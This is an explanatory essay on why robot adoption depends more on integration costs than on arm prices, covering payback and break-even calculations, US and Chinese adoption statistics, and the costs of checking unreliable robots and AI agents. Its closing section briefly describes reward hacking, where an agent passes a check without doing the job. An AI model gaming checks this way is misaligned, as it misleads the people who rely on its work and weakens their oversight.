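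The robot must also coordinate with other machines. Before an arm reaches into a lathe, it needs a signal that the door is open, and before it lets go of a part, it needs a signal that the lathe has gripped it. If a signal is wrong, the arm can drive a part into a closed door. Firms usually send these signals through a programmable logic controller, a small industrial computer that coordinates equipment. Large manufacturers told Sanneman and her colleagues that connecting new robots to machinery and systems 15 to 20 years old was a burden. Lowercase, the eyeglass maker, avoided some of this work by having its arm press the cutting machine's start button as a person would.

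The team then runs the cell on real parts and fixes whatever stops it, a stage called *commissioning*. The firm may have to halt the old process before the new one is reliable. *Industrial Robot Integration* puts commissioning and training at only 5 to 8% of the installed cost, but that figure appears to exclude lost production. Hendey tells buyers to count the downtime during installation and the weeks before the staff trust the system.

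Training can leave a firm dependent on a few people. At the Ohio metalworking company that bought a robot for Navy welds, only five welding engineers could use it. Minner advises a small manufacturer to pick one employee who will learn the system alongside the installers and has enough authority to make engineering and production cooperate. Involving the people who do the job now also helps. Sanneman and her colleagues learned that in some of the companies that planned robots without involving their line workers, workers often disliked or distrusted the machines.

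A robot cell needs maintenance for as long as the firm uses it. The arm is rarely the first part to fail. Makers aim for thousands of hours without failure, and 16,000 hours is about eight years of single-shift work. Gripper jaws, cables and fixtures tend to wear out sooner. The product can also change, and small changes to a production line can mean calling the integrator back. If the firm hasn't budgeted for this work, it may go back to doing the job by hand. Berger and her colleagues heard of fairly recent robots that stood idle on factory floors.

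### The robot's share of the bill

Of the 44 American manufacturers that Berger and her colleagues visited, 34 had fewer than 500 workers. Apart from the car-parts supplier with 105 robots, these smaller firms reported buying about five robots in total over five years, three in Arizona, one in Ohio and one in Massachusetts. Tom Ryden, the director of the industry group MassRobotics, confirmed the companies' estimate that the robot itself makes up about a quarter of the installed cost.

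The sample was small and not random, since over half of the firms had taken part in an earlier MIT study. But the European interviews gave similar results, even though those companies mostly made robots or already used them. A large integrator told Sanneman and her colleagues that robots were now inexpensive but integration was not.

Other estimates of the arm's share of the total cost range from about a sixth to more than half. Shah says integration generally costs four to five times as much as the robot, Brown reports, which makes the arm 17 to 20% of the total. In McKinsey's *The age of thinking machines*, Ani Kelkar, a partner at the firm, recalls that large projects spent five dollars on safety systems and infrastructure for every dollar spent on a robot, which also puts the arm at about 17%. The IFR estimated that the world's factories bought $16.5 billion worth of robots in 2018, Drives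 & Controls reported, or about a third of the roughly $50 billion they spent once software, other equipment and engineering are included.

Recent figures from vendors put the arm's share higher. EVS Robot's *How Much Does a Cobot Cost?* (2026), a seller's price guide, gives $25,000 to $60,000 for a cobot arm and $40,000 to $150,000 for a working system. If the low and high ends go together, the arm is between 40% and 63% of the cost. Simple jobs with light parts may really cost that little to set up, but a company that sells arms also has a reason to make the rest look cheap. *Industrial Robot Integration*, whose publisher sells engineering, has the most detailed breakdown:

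| Item | Share of installed cost | Typical spending |
|---|---|---|
| Arm and controller | 30–40% | $40,000–$90,000 |
| Gripper or other tool | 10–20% | $12,000–$40,000 |
| Fixtures and supply of parts | 10–15% | $10,000–$30,000 |
| Safety guards and scanners | 8–12% | $8,000–$25,000 |
| Controls, integration and programming | 25–35% | $35,000–$80,000 |
| Commissioning and training | 5–8% | $6,000–$15,000 |

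The items add up to between $111,000 and $280,000. Hendey gives a similar range for a complete welding cell, $120,000 to $500,000 or more.

Integration costs lengthen a buyer's *payback period*, the time it takes for savings to cover the cost. Suppose a robot cell has an installed cost of $120,000, including $30,000 for the arm, and saves the firm $40,000 a year. Its payback period is three years.

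| Case | Installed cost | Payback period |
|---|---|---|
| Original prices | $120,000 | 3 years |
| Arm at half price | $105,000 | 2.6 years |
| Free arm | $90,000 | 2.25 years |
| Arm at full price, all other costs halved | $75,000 | 1.9 years |

If the arm made up a third of the installed cost, as in the IFR's figures, halving its price would cut the total by only a sixth. Halving the other costs would cut the total by a third, as much as getting the arm for free.

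Maintenance can cancel out all the benefit of a price cut. If the cell with the half-price arm needs $5,000 of maintenance a year, the net saving falls to $35,000 a year and the payback period returns to three years.

The result also depends on how much work the cell gets. In an invented example from Le Fil Robotique, a cell costs €210,000 to install and €30,000 a year to run, for a total of €300,000 over three years. If it drives 120,000 screws correctly each year, each one costs €0.83. At 80,000 a year, each costs €1.25, so losing a third of the volume raises the unit cost by half.

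### Moving the robot to another job

Makers advertise cobots as machines that a firm can move from job to job. But in the example above, a firm that already owns an idle arm, like a buyer who gets one free, could still have to spend up to $90,000 on a gripper, fixtures, safety work and other integration costs before the arm could do a new job.

Some of that spending carries over to a second job. The firm may be able to reuse the stand and the safety scanner, and its staff will know the controls. If a third of the $90,000 carries over, the second job costs $60,000 to set up. At a saving of $40,000 a year, the firm recovers this in a year and a half, but it would lose $20,000 on a one-year order. An owner with short orders may therefore sensibly leave a robot idle even though it works perfectly.

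Berger and her colleagues attribute much of the cost to everything around the robot. When a firm wants to switch a robot to a new task, the equipment that brings parts to the arm and takes them away is already set up for the old one, and small firms often lack the skills to change it. One chief executive still had robots from the 1980s in a dusty corner of his warehouse. When demand fell sharply for the parts that robots made at a large plant in Pennsylvania, the company moved both the robots and the job to another division.

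Artaic, a Boston company that makes mosaics for large commercial surfaces, uses robots for the tedious work of placing tiles. But customers also want samples within two days, and employees place the tiles for those by hand, guided by lights from a screen the owner built for the purpose.

Easy programming removes only part of the cost of installing a robot. At Lowercase, the code took about an hour of a week-long installation. The engineering firm's breakdown groups programming with controls and integration, which together make up 25 to 35% of the total. If all three were free, a $120,000 cell would still cost around $84,000 and take 2.1 years to pay back. Free programming alone would save less.

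### What has become cheaper since 2025

Makers have gone furthest in reducing integration work with ready-made cells for common jobs. Standard Bots, an American robot maker, sells a welding package from $75,000 that includes the arm, power source, wire feeder, torch and software, according to *Standard Bots Full-Stack Advantage*, a profile by the investment-research firm Sacra. Standard Bots designed the controls to work together, so a welder can teach the robot its path and set the welding voltage in the same tablet app. American Machinist's *Integrated Automation for Job Shops* (2026) announces a cobot package that operators set up from the control panel of the machine tool it serves, which should remove much of the work of connecting the robot to the machine.

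These packages save money because the maker solves a problem once and sells the solution many times. In the example above, a cell that cost $75,000 in total would pay for itself in 1.9 years, the same payback time as halving every cost except the arm's. But the starting price is unlikely to be the whole cost. Sacra's list of what the welding package includes has no fixtures, which depend on the customer's parts. Ready-made cells also suit only jobs that many customers share, so a shop with an unusual process still needs a custom design.

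Simulation lets an integrator test a layout before anyone moves a machine. But someone first has to build an accurate model of the workplace, which can cost a small firm more than the simulation saves. *RobotGraffiti* aims to reduce that work with augmented reality, which overlays computer images on a view of the real room. The firm could then look for a good position for the robot without modelling the whole workplace by hand. This would make the layout, and perhaps some of the programming, cheaper. It would help less with problems that a model leaves out, such as an oily part that slips from the gripper.

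Learned models could cut costs further. A robot using one has learned from examples or practice how to respond to what it senses, instead of following a list of positions. This could replace some programming and some fixtures, since the arm could adjust to a part that sits askew. *Models Matter* (2026), a study of robots that learn jobs involving physical contact, estimates that its system cost about $60,000. The system used a robot that cost $30,000 with its gripper, and it needed no camera system, custom tools or cell integration. This was a minimal set-up, and the paper acknowledges that full industrial installations typically need more. *Robotic Foundation Models for Industrial Control* (2026), a survey of large, general-purpose robot models, still lists system cost and integration with existing plants among the obstacles to using them in industry.

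Kelkar thinks that AI and easier programming are already improving on the five-to-one ratio he saw in large projects, though he gives no new figure. He also says that learned models could add testing costs. A robot that makes its own decisions will not repeat the same movement every time, so the user has to think through which situations to test, how the robot might behave when conditions change and what it would do around people. Firms that save on programming may therefore have to spend more on testing.

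## Why large firms automate first

Installing a work cell costs about the same whether the cell makes a thousand parts or ten million. Economists call this a *fixed cost*. A large firm can usually spread this cost over more parts, so large firms can be expected to automate first, as they do in the United States.

### Break-even volume

The *break-even volume* is the number of parts at which a machine has saved as much as it cost. It equals the installed cost divided by the saving per part, so a robot cell that costs $120,000 to install and saves 10 cents a part breaks even after 1.2 million parts. A factory that makes 2 million of these parts a year reaches that volume in a little over seven months. One that makes 200,000 a year needs six years, and its customer may redesign the part or switch suppliers before then.

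Even if the cell's $30,000 arm were free, the break-even volume would be 900,000 parts, or four and a half years of production for the smaller factory.

A firm spreads integration costs over the volume of each job, so a large firm that divides its output among thousands of products can have the same trouble as a job shop. But large firms have other ways to spread these costs. They can copy a working cell onto a second line without paying for the design again, employ robot engineers and keep them busy all year, or send an idle robot to another division.

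### A model of the decision

Békés, Bonfiglioli and colleagues (2025), in *Integrators and Robot Adoption*, turn this reasoning into a formula that also allows for the extra sales a firm wins by cutting its costs. In their model, making a product takes many tasks. Workers can do all of them, and machines can do some. By paying a fixed cost, f, a firm can hand a further share of the tasks, κ (kappa), to machines. It does so if

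revenue × (r^(−κ(σ−1)) − 1) > σf

Here revenue means the firm's revenue if it did not automate. The price of capital, r, is the cost of having a machine do a unit of work, divided by the cost of having a worker do it. The price elasticity of demand, σ (sigma), is roughly the percentage by which the number of units sold rises when the firm cuts its price by 1%.

Suppose machines cost a firm half as much as workers (r = 0.5) and could take over another tenth of its tasks (κ = 0.1), with σ = 4.

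1. Automating multiplies the cost of each unit by r^κ, or 0.93, so the unit cost falls by about 7%.
2. The firm cuts its price to match and sells more, which raises its revenue by about 23%.
3. In this model, profit before the fixed cost is revenue divided by σ, here a quarter. Automating therefore adds a quarter of the extra revenue to profit, and it pays if that is more than f.

If the firm spreads the cost of a $120,000 installation over three years, f is $40,000 a year, and the firm needs revenue of about $692,000 to justify automating. The table shows how that threshold changes.

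| Machine cost relative to wage (r) | Fixed cost per year (f) | Revenue needed |
|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | $40,000 | $692,000 |
| 0.25 | $40,000 | $310,000 |
| 0.5 | $20,000 | $346,000 |
| 0.1 | $40,000 | $161,000 |
| 0.05 | $40,000 | $110,000 |
| 0.1 | $20,000 | $80,000 |

A lower r increases the saving on every unit, so automation becomes profitable for smaller firms. It does not change f, which the firm pays regardless of output. Halving f halves the firm size at which automation becomes profitable. Halving the price of machines lowers that threshold by slightly more than half when machines cost half as much as workers, but by only a third when they cost a tenth as much.

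A $30,000 robot arm that runs for 16,000 hours costs less than $2 an hour, a small fraction of an American factory wage. Further price cuts therefore probably do less to encourage adoption than they once did, and the cost of integrating the arm matters more.

The threshold also depends on the share of the firm's tasks that machines could take over. If that share were 1% instead of 10%, the threshold in the first row would rise from $692,000 to $7.6 million. If it were zero, the left side of the formula would also be zero and no price would be low enough.

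The model lets a firm buy exactly as much machine time as it needs, but robots are sold whole. For a small shop that would run an arm two hours a day, the arm's price therefore behaves like part of the fixed cost.

### Robot use by size in the United States

The US Census Bureau runs the Annual Business Survey with the federal National Center for Science and Engineering Statistics (NCSES). According to NCSES, the Bureau sent the 2023 survey to 850,000 firms, chosen to represent 4.9 million, and 62% responded. The Body Problem's *The Robots Nobody Bought*, a newsletter article based on the official tables, reports that 1.3% of firms used robots in production, 13% used specialised equipment and 32% used specialised software.

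The gap between robots and specialised equipment is more surprising. The Census Bureau's *Three Results From Recent Research on Advanced Technology Use and Automation* (2023) includes definitions from an earlier survey, which describe dedicated equipment as machinery that automatically carries out a preset task. If firms understood "specialised equipment" in roughly the same way in 2023, about ten times as many used a machine built for one task as used a robot that could do many. A packaging machine arrives with most of the design work done, and its maker spreads the cost of that work across many buyers.

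Robot use also rises with firm size. NCSES's *Use of robotics as a production technology for goods and services* covers 2016 to 2018 and separates low, moderate and high use. Added together, they give these rates:

| Employees | Firms using robots |
|---|---|
| 1–4 | 1.2% |
| 5–9 | 1.8% |
| 10–19 | 2.5% |
| 20–49 | 2.8% |
| 50–99 | 5.0% |
| All firms, including larger ones | 1.8% |

The Body Problem reports that in the 2023 survey the rate was 0.8% among firms with one to four employees and 21.5% among those with 25,000 or more. The overall rate was 1.3%, compared with 1.8% previously, but the two figures are a poor guide to the trend because the Bureau changed the answer choices. The rates for the largest firms are also based on few companies and have wide margins of error.

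Many American firms make nothing a robot could handle, so factories are a better test. The 2022 Economic Census asked about robots at individual plants. *The Body Problem* reports that 6.4% of manufacturing plants had them. The share ranged from 1.6% of plants with five workers or fewer to 41% of those with 1,000 or more. A plant counts as having robots if it has active ones, bought any that year or spent money on robotic equipment. In *Manufacturing Industrial Robotic Equipment* (2025), the Census Bureau gives a response rate of 60% and warns that these experimental statistics may not meet all of its quality standards.

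The 6.4% is lower than the 11.1% of plants that had robots in 2019, according to *The Characteristics and Geographic Distribution of Robot Hubs in U.S. Manufacturing Establishments* (Brynjolfsson, Buffington and colleagues, 2023). The 11.1% comes from a survey that leaves out roughly the smallest two-thirds of plants, which probably explains most of the difference. The share of manufacturing workers whose plants had robots barely changed, from 25.7% in 2019 to about a quarter in 2022.

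Brynjolfsson and colleagues also found that, within the same industry, larger plants were still much more likely to have robots. This makes it harder to argue that large plants have robots only because car makers run large plants. A plant's age made no clear difference. Some of the link between size and robots may exist because robots help plants grow. The survey answers are also rough. Among single-plant manufacturers that answered both this survey and the Annual Business Survey, a significant share gave answers that seemed inconsistent.

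The Body Problem reports that manufacturers spent $3.9 billion on robotic equipment in 2022, of which plants with 100 to 500 workers spent $1.4 billion, more than any other size group. Only about 2% of the plants with robots have 1,000 workers or more. A firm evidently does not have to be very large to automate, but few firms with a dozen employees do.

*A Time to Act* (2025), a report by the American technology-policy think tank ITIF, gives payback periods of 1.2 to 2 years for companies with 150 to 200 employees and two to five years for those with 200 to 500. These figures seem to contradict the fixed-cost account, which implies that larger companies should recover their money sooner. Larger companies probably show longer payback periods because the figures cover only firms that bought robots. A smaller firm tends to buy only when it has an unusually suitable job, while a larger one automates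 its best job first and then moves on to less profitable ones.

### "Not applicable"

The Body Problem reports that 71% of firms in the 2023 survey answered that robots were "not applicable" to their business. That is true for a dental practice or a title company. But 55% of manufacturers gave the same answer, while only about a third said it of specialised software or equipment.

A manufacturer could mean by it that no robot can do the work, or that a robot could, but would cost so much to set up that the owner has never seriously considered one. In the formula, κ is zero in the first case and f is too high in the second.

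The newsletter The Body Problem compared small and large firms, leaving out those that answered "not applicable" or "don't know". Among the remaining firms, about 19% of the smallest used robots, against 79% of the largest. For software, the shares were 78% and 92%. The newsletter concludes that small firms want robots as much as large ones do but cannot afford to install them.

Much of the gap in robot use between the largest and smallest firms comes from whether they regard robots as applicable. Only 4.1% of the smallest firms gave an answer implying that robots applied to them, compared with 27.3% of the largest, a nearly sevenfold difference. Among firms that regarded robots as applicable, the largest were four times as likely to use one. Together, these two differences mean that the largest firms used robots at about 27 times the rate of the smallest. Only the first difference, which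 is the larger, is open to both readings.

The pattern among factories suggests that "too much trouble" is a large part of the answer, because even the smallest plants in the Economic Census make things. But the pattern isn't conclusive, because a cabinet shop with five workers may build every kitchen differently, unlike a furniture factory with 1,000 workers in the same industry. Ready-made cells for common jobs, such as the welding packages now on sale, could provide a better test. If small metalworkers who once answered "not applicable" start buying these cells, many probably meant that a robot was too much trouble.

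### What integrators do for smaller firms

A firm without robot engineers can hire an integrator, and Békés and colleagues add this choice to their model. An integrator lowers the fixed cost, because the firm does not need its own specialists, but charges a mark-up on each unit of machine work. In the model, the smallest firms do not automate, mid-sized firms use an integrator, and the largest install robots themselves because they use so much machine work that the mark-up would cost them more than a team of engineers.

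The team then looked for this pattern in Hungary, where firms report purchases from other firms to the tax authority. They compiled a list of 352 integrators from industry directories, customs records and purchases from robot suppliers. The team counted any firm that spent at least €15,000 with an integrator in a year as a buyer. The number of buyers rose from 1,766 in 2015 to 3,216 in 2021.

Among firms that were active throughout those years, 3,762 adopted robots. Of these, 95% bought through integrators and the other 177 imported robots directly. Within the same industry, the direct importers had about twice as many employees as the integrators' customers and 2.6 times the sales. The integrators' customers had roughly three times as many employees as firms that did not adopt robots, so integrators seem to have brought robots to medium-sized firms more than to very small ones.

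The 95% is probably somewhat too high. The tax records do not show what a firm bought, so some of those purchases may have been other machinery or services. The customs data also omit many small importers, because firms must report purchases from elsewhere in the EU only if the total exceeds a threshold, about €300,000 a year for part of the period. A small Hungarian firm that bought one robot arm straight from Germany might therefore not appear as a direct importer. These omissions would also make direct importers look larger, on average, than they are. Even so, a great many firms would have to be missing to overturn the main finding.

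Békés and colleagues also found that the average robot purchase equaled 3.8% of a firm's sales, and that 36% of adopters bought only once in seven years. Direct importers were about twice as likely to spread their purchases fairly evenly over those years. A firm that buys only once pays to learn how to choose and run a robot, then never uses most of that knowledge again.

Suppose an integrator needs 200 hours to design a robot cell, at $100 an hour. A car plant that orders ten identical cells pays $2,000 per cell for the design. A job shop that orders one pays the full $20,000, unless the integrator accepts a smaller profit. The job shop is also more likely to need a new design when its next customer order arrives.

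These small jobs are also unattractive to integrators after installation. In *Universal Robots Struggles to Find System Integrators to Support Growth*, an analysis for ABI Research, Chowdhury (2024) explains that integrators who work with large robot makers earn most of their revenue from service contracts. A factory with a dozen robots from one maker is a good customer, and adding a cobot from the same maker is easy. A small firm usually wants one or two robots, often with a camera or software from a start-up. An engineer who can maintain one start-up's welding system may not know another's gripping system, and systems that use cameras need frequent attention.

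Cheap arms can give integrators less reason to take on small customers. Universal Robots builds its cobots from modules that are easy to replace, which helps firms that already have one but, Chowdhury notes, reduces what integrators can charge for service and repair. He suggests that remote operators could clear some faults without a site visit, although he does not expect this to solve the whole problem.

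Where integrators set up also seems to matter. Brynjolfsson and colleagues found that an American area with at least one integrator was 20 to 25 percentage points more likely to be a "robot hub", a place with far more robots than expected from its industries and workforce. But integrators also open offices where they already have customers, so the figure overstates the effect a new integrator would have in a town without robots.

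### Renting a robot

If the fixed cost keeps a firm from automating, a supplier could pay it instead. Some suppliers rent out robots or charge by the hour or by the part. Renting only the arm helps little because most of the cost is for other things, so the supplier has to provide the whole cell to make a real difference.

Suppose the supplier provides the $120,000 cell for $4,000 a month, so that it recovers its money after two and a half years. If the customer loses its contract and returns the cell after one year, the supplier has collected $48,000. It can also reuse the arm, worth $30,000 if it is as good as new, and perhaps a third of the other equipment and work, worth another $30,000. The supplier is still $12,000 short, before repairs and interest.

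Payment by the part shifts even more of the risk to the supplier. If a part costs 10 cents less to make with the robot and the supplier charges 8 cents for each one, the customer saves 2 cents per part and owes nothing when orders stop. The supplier needs 1.5 million parts to recover its money. A sensible supplier will therefore insist on a long contract or a minimum volume, which returns much of the risk to the customer.

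So renting does not remove the fixed cost. It lowers f and raises r in the formula, as an integrator does. A job that will never make enough parts to cover the cost of its cell is still not worth automating. But a robot supplier can bear the risk more easily than a small factory can. With a hundred customers, it can expect some to leave early and set its prices accordingly. Renting would have suited the Tesla supplier who did not buy a robot because he did not know how much Tesla would order.

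Renting works best for standard jobs, because the supplier can move a returned robot cell to the next customer with few changes. Shops with unusual parts have the hardest time finding an integrator, and rental companies also have the most reason to avoid them.

A supplier that charges less upfront and more in running fees also needs someone to lend it money in the meantime. Chowdhury thinks this pricing could help cobots spread, but it would make a start-up's early revenue look worse and might frighten its investors. He adds that Universal Robots could carry more of the cost for its partners, though its shareholders would be unlikely to welcome that.

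### Why China installs most of the world's new robots

Factories in China installed 354,000 industrial robots in 2025, 20% more than the year before and 59% of the world total, according to IFR data reported in Xinhua's *China remains world's largest industrial robot market* (2026). China has long production runs, local robot makers, low prices and a government that promotes robots. Under the fixed-cost account, the long production runs matter most.

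Much of the evidence supports this explanation. Electronics makers installed 96,400 of the robots, car makers 78,900, and metal and machinery firms 78,700, together 72% of the total. Electronics and car makers in particular tend to make the same products in very large numbers.

Brazil is a small test of the same idea. Robot installations there rose by 38% in 2025, to almost 4,300. IFR says car makers installed almost 2,100 of those, more than three times as many as the year before, and thinks the most likely cause was Chinese car companies building plants in Brazil. Car makers' installations rose by more than the national total, so installations in other industries must have fallen.

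China also has a huge number of factory workers, so it still has fewer robots per worker than Japan, Germany and South Korea, even though it buys more robots than any of them. In June 2026 IFR put China's robot density at 166 robots per 10,000 manufacturing employees, compared with 446 in Japan, 449 in Germany and 1,220 in South Korea.

The density of 166 robots per 10,000 workers is far below the 470 that the IFR gave earlier, which Yicai Global's *China's Industrial Robot Installations Rose 5% Last Year Amid Global Decline* reports as third in the world. The number of robots in China did not fall, so the federation has probably changed its count of workers. With about 2 million robots, a density of 470 implies some 43 million workers and a density of 166 implies about 122 million. Anyone who cites China as the most automated large economy may be using the old count.

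China is catching up quickly, though. In 2025 it installed about 17% as many robots as it already had, compared with about 9% in the rest of the world.

Price is the main rival explanation. The average cobot costs less than half as much in China as elsewhere, so if low prices were bringing in many small firms, China's share of the world's cobots should be well above its share of all industrial robots. Its share of cobots is slightly lower, at 54.7% compared with 59% of all industrial robots, although the two figures come from different organisations. Wages are also lower in China than in Germany or Japan, so a robot saves less there. In 2025, installations in China by foreign suppliers rose 27%, while those by Chinese suppliers, who generally sell cheaper robots, rose 15%.

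Prices outside China suggest the same thing, but less clearly. IFR's *Top 5 Global Robotics Trends 2026* (2026) values the world's annual robot installations at $16.7 billion, or about $31,000 for each robot installed in 2024, down from about $40,000 in 2018. Between 2018 and 2024, annual installations rose by about an eighth in Europe and fell by about a tenth in the Americas. However, part of the drop in the average price is due to cheap robots sold within China, so prices may have fallen less for European and American buyers.

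Local suppliers' help with integration may matter more than their prices. In 2024, Chinese robot makers outsold foreign ones in China for the first time, according to IFR's *China Tops World Record of 2 Million Factory Robots* (2025). A customer near its robot's maker can get help sooner, and integration is largely skilled labour, which probably costs less in China too. Both would lower the fixed cost of integration.

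The IFR's president, Jane Heffner, credits a national robotics strategy that began ten years ago. IFR's *China Makes AI-powered Robots Core of National Strategy* (2026) adds that China's new five-year plan puts robots at the centre of its industrial policy. Subsidies could bring automation to firms that would not otherwise recover their installation costs, but Müller observes that such support reaches only companies that already see robots as a solution to their problems. He recommends that governments support integrators as well.

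National totals cannot show how much long production runs, subsidies and cheap integration each contributed to China's robot use. Figures by plant size would help, because long production runs would put most of the robots in large plants, as in the United States, while subsidies and cheap integration should have brought many into small ones.

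## What unreliable automation costs

A robot cell saves money only while it runs, and the payback examples so far have not included stoppages. A cell stops whenever the arm meets an exception, such as a part lying upside down or a gripper that has closed on nothing. An AI agent that makes a mistake often carries on and hands in its work, so the firm has to pay someone to look for the mistake.

### Stops and attendants

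A cell's *cycle time* is how long the arm takes to handle one part and return for the next. Its *downtime* is the time it is stopped when it should be working. A fast arm can still produce little if it stops often and nobody is there to restart it.

A robot arm that loads a machine every 20 seconds handles 180 parts an hour. If it fails on one part in 100, it stops about once every 33 minutes of work. If a worker beside it clears each fault in two minutes, the arm still handles about 170 parts an hour. If the worker is across the building and the arm waits 15 minutes each time, output falls to about 124.

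The firm must either lose almost a third of its output or keep someone close by. That person spends less than 6% of the time clearing faults, but the firm pays for the whole hour unless they have other work within earshot. Ten such cells in one room could share an attendant, who would be busy a little over half the time, but a shop with one arm can't share the attendant this way. B.I.C. partly avoids this problem because an employee already has to reload the arm about every half hour.

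Running a cell overnight with nobody there takes far better reliability. Eight hours at this pace is 1,440 parts, and an arm that fails on one part in 100 is practically certain to stop before morning. An arm that fails on one in 1,000 gets through the night without stopping about one night in four. For a 90% chance of a full night's work, an arm can fail on only about one part in 13,700.

A robot that makes a mistake and keeps going can be worse than one that stops. If a welding robot misses the joint, the firm finds out only when someone inspects the part or a customer sends it back. An imprecise arm like Baxter's needs watching for the same reason.

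Remote operation lets one attendant cover machines in many places. In November 2023 the robotaxi company Cruise, then owned mostly by General Motors, told CNBC that each of its driverless cars called on a remote assistant every four to five miles. Its chief executive, Kyle Vogt, said the cars spent 2 to 4% of their time getting help. The company had about one assistant for every 15 to 20 cars. An assistant covering 20 cars that each need help 4% of the time is busy 80% of the time. The other 20% is left free because calls overlap and a car in traffic can't wait long.

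Remote assistants also did only part of the labour. The New York Times reported the same month that Cruise had about 1.5 operations workers for every car. An assistant could advise a car on how to get past an obstacle, but someone had to go out to a car that had broken down. Chowdhury suggests that remote operators could clear some cobots' faults, but they too would need someone on site. An operator can use the robot's camera to show the arm where to grip a part but can't retrieve one that fell behind the conveyor. Remote operators would help small shops most, because a shop's only robot could then share an attendant with robots in other firms.

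### The cost of delegating a task

A formula for the average cost of handing over a task works for a robot or an AI agent. The firm pays *a* to run the agent and *c* to check the result. The agent succeeds with probability *p*. When it fails, the check catches a share *d* of the failures, and a person then does the task at a cost of *w*. The other failures slip through, and each one causes a loss of *L*. The average cost per task is

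a + c + (1 − p)·d·w + (1 − p)(1 − d)·L

Suppose a person would do the task for $100. The agent costs $5 to run, a check costs $20 and catches nine failures in ten, and an uncaught failure costs $1,000. If the agent succeeds 80% of the time:

- Running and checking cost $5 + $20 = $25.
- Caught failures cost 0.2 × 0.9 × $100 = $18.
- Uncaught failures cost 0.2 × 0.1 × $1,000 = $20.

The total is $63, below $100. At a success rate of 50%, the total is $120, and the firm should keep giving the task to a person. That holds even if the agent is free, because the total would still be $115. With these numbers, delegating saves money once the success rate exceeds about 61%.

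| Change | Cost at 80% success | Cost at 50% success |
|---|---|---|
| None | $63 | $120 |
| Free agent | $58 | $115 |
| Check costs half as much | $53 | $110 |
| Half as many uncaught failures (d = 0.95) | $54 | $97.50 |
| Uncaught failure costs half as much | $53 | $95 |
| Half as many failures | $44 | $72.50 |

Making the agent free helps least in both columns, much as a free arm did little to lower the price of a robot cell. The size of the loss from a failure matters most when the loss is large. If an uncaught failure costs $10,000, the agent has to succeed about 93% of the time to be worth using.

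The firm can also skip the check. Checking is worthwhile as long as it costs less than (1 − p)·d·(L − w), the average saving from catching failures before they do damage. At an 80% success rate, a $20 check saves $162 on average. Above about 97.5%, it saves less than $20, and the firm would do better to let the agent work unchecked. But a firm only learns an agent's success rate by checking its work, so it makes sense to keep checking a sample.

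The formula understates the case for agents because it assumes that people never make mistakes. If employees also fail, without anyone noticing, on 2% of these tasks, a person really costs $120 per task, and the minimum success rate at which delegating saves money drops from 61% to about 54%. The formula also assumes that when someone catches a failure, they start again from scratch. Often they can use some of the agent's work, though sometimes understanding bad work takes longer than redoing it.

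*Reliability, Embeddedness, and Agency* (Alpay and Alpay, 2025) uses a similar formula, which adds the cost of time, the chance of failure multiplied by the cost of a failure, and a cost for switching between programs and being interrupted. It does not separate failures that someone catches from those that nobody does, so it can't measure what a better check is worth. Including interruptions is useful, though, because an agent that asks its user a question every ten minutes may be cheap to run and still take up most of the user's attention.

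### Small errors over long tasks

A simple calculation suggests that even a low error rate can make long tasks likely to fail. If a task has 100 steps, the agent gets each one right 99% of the time, and a single mistake ruins the result, the chance of success is 0.99^100, or about 37%. At 99.9% per step, it is about 90%.

Coey argues in *On Jaggedness* that one bad step can matter more than all the others. If an agent gets nine steps of a ten-step task right 99% of the time and the other step right only half the time, it succeeds on about 46% of attempts. Making the nine good steps perfect raises that to only 50%, while bringing the weak step up to 99% raises it to 90%. An agent can therefore improve at most of a job without becoming much more useful.

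The calculation understates the chance of success when the agent can notice and repair its mistakes. Suppose that after every ten steps it runs a test that catches 90% of errors, and repeats those ten steps if the test fails. The chance of finishing the 100-step task correctly rises from 37% to about 90% with about 9% more work, even though the agent is no more accurate at each step.

Repeated attempts help only if they fail for different reasons and there is a way to tell good attempts from bad ones. The handbook *Engineering Reliable Coding Agents* (2026) therefore recommends reporting both how often at least one of several attempts succeeds and how often all of them do. If an agent succeeds 80% of the time and its attempts are independent, at least one of three succeeds 99% of the time and all three succeed 51% of the time. A firm with a reliable test can get close to the 99% rate, but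 one that runs the same report every Monday without a test should expect three good reports in a row only about half the time.

When nobody catches a mistake, later work can depend on it. OpenAI published a large set of mathematical results from an internal model on October 6, 2026. The Rundown AI's *OpenAI says agents finish nearly half of tasks* (2026) reports that the next day OpenAI withdrew three manuscripts, because a sign error had undermined an argument and the work that depended on it, and revised fourteen others. The sign error was published even though mathematics is among the easier subjects to check and OpenAI had released formal versions of many of its proofs.

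### How often agents finish the job

OpenAI has also measured how often agents complete ordinary work for its own researchers. OpenAI's *Research acceleration* (2026) groups the tasks by how long a person would have needed. The results, as given in EconoTimes' *OpenAI Finds Coding Agents’ Estimated Success Rates Vary by Task* (2026), count only tasks that the agent completed without human help:

| Time a person would need | March 2026 | October 2026 |
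|---|---|---|
| 2–4 hours | 23% | 46% |
| 4–8 hours | 13% | 35% |

Success also depended heavily on the kind of work. Between August and mid-October, OpenAI estimated success rates of 79% for watching training runs for problems and 25% for writing the code that runs finished models for users. OpenAI warned that researchers may have changed which tasks they delegated, so some of the improvement since March may come from people learning what to delegate. That helps the firm, but the agents themselves may have improved by less than the success rates did.

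These figures are a rough test of the compounding argument. If errors compounded, an agent that completes 46% of three-hour tasks should complete about 21% of six-hour tasks, since 0.46 × 0.46 is 0.21. OpenAI's agents completed 35% of tasks in the longer band. For March, the same calculation gives 5%, but the agents completed 13%. This could be because agents repair their own mistakes, or because researchers hand over a long task only when it is unusually well suited to an agent, and the published figures aren't enough to tell which.

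At 46%, the example task from earlier would cost $128, more than the $100 it costs for a person to do it. This seems to contradict the behaviour of OpenAI's researchers, who use agents all the time. In a survey of 101 of them, reported by The Rundown AI, the median respondent said they would give up 40% of their team's headcount to keep frontier agents for three months. OpenAI sells these agents and the trade was hypothetical, but the answer is hard to reconcile with a tool that loses money on every task.

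Most of the puzzle probably comes from assuming that when an agent needs help, a person must do the whole task from scratch. In OpenAI's September report, more than half of the successful four-to-eight-hour tasks had needed a person to step in, according to The Rundown AI. If a person can fix a caught failure for $30 instead of redoing the task for $100, the cost at a 46% success rate falls from $128 to $94. An agent that needs help half the time can therefore be worth using if the help is quick. A welding robot that needed help with every second part would be useless, because parts arrive every few seconds and an attendant would have to stay with it constantly.

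Running costs are also substantial in this kind of work. The median OpenAI researcher used $2,400 worth of agents a day in October at list prices, and researchers at the 90th percentile used $23,000. A price cut would matter much more here than in the $5 example.

### Agents that cheat

An agent can produce something that passes a check without doing the job. Researchers call this *reward hacking* when the agent exploits the way its work is scored. It lowers *d*, the share of failures the check catches. If *d* in the earlier example drops from 90% to 50%, the cost at 80% success rises from $63 to $135, and delegating no longer saves money.

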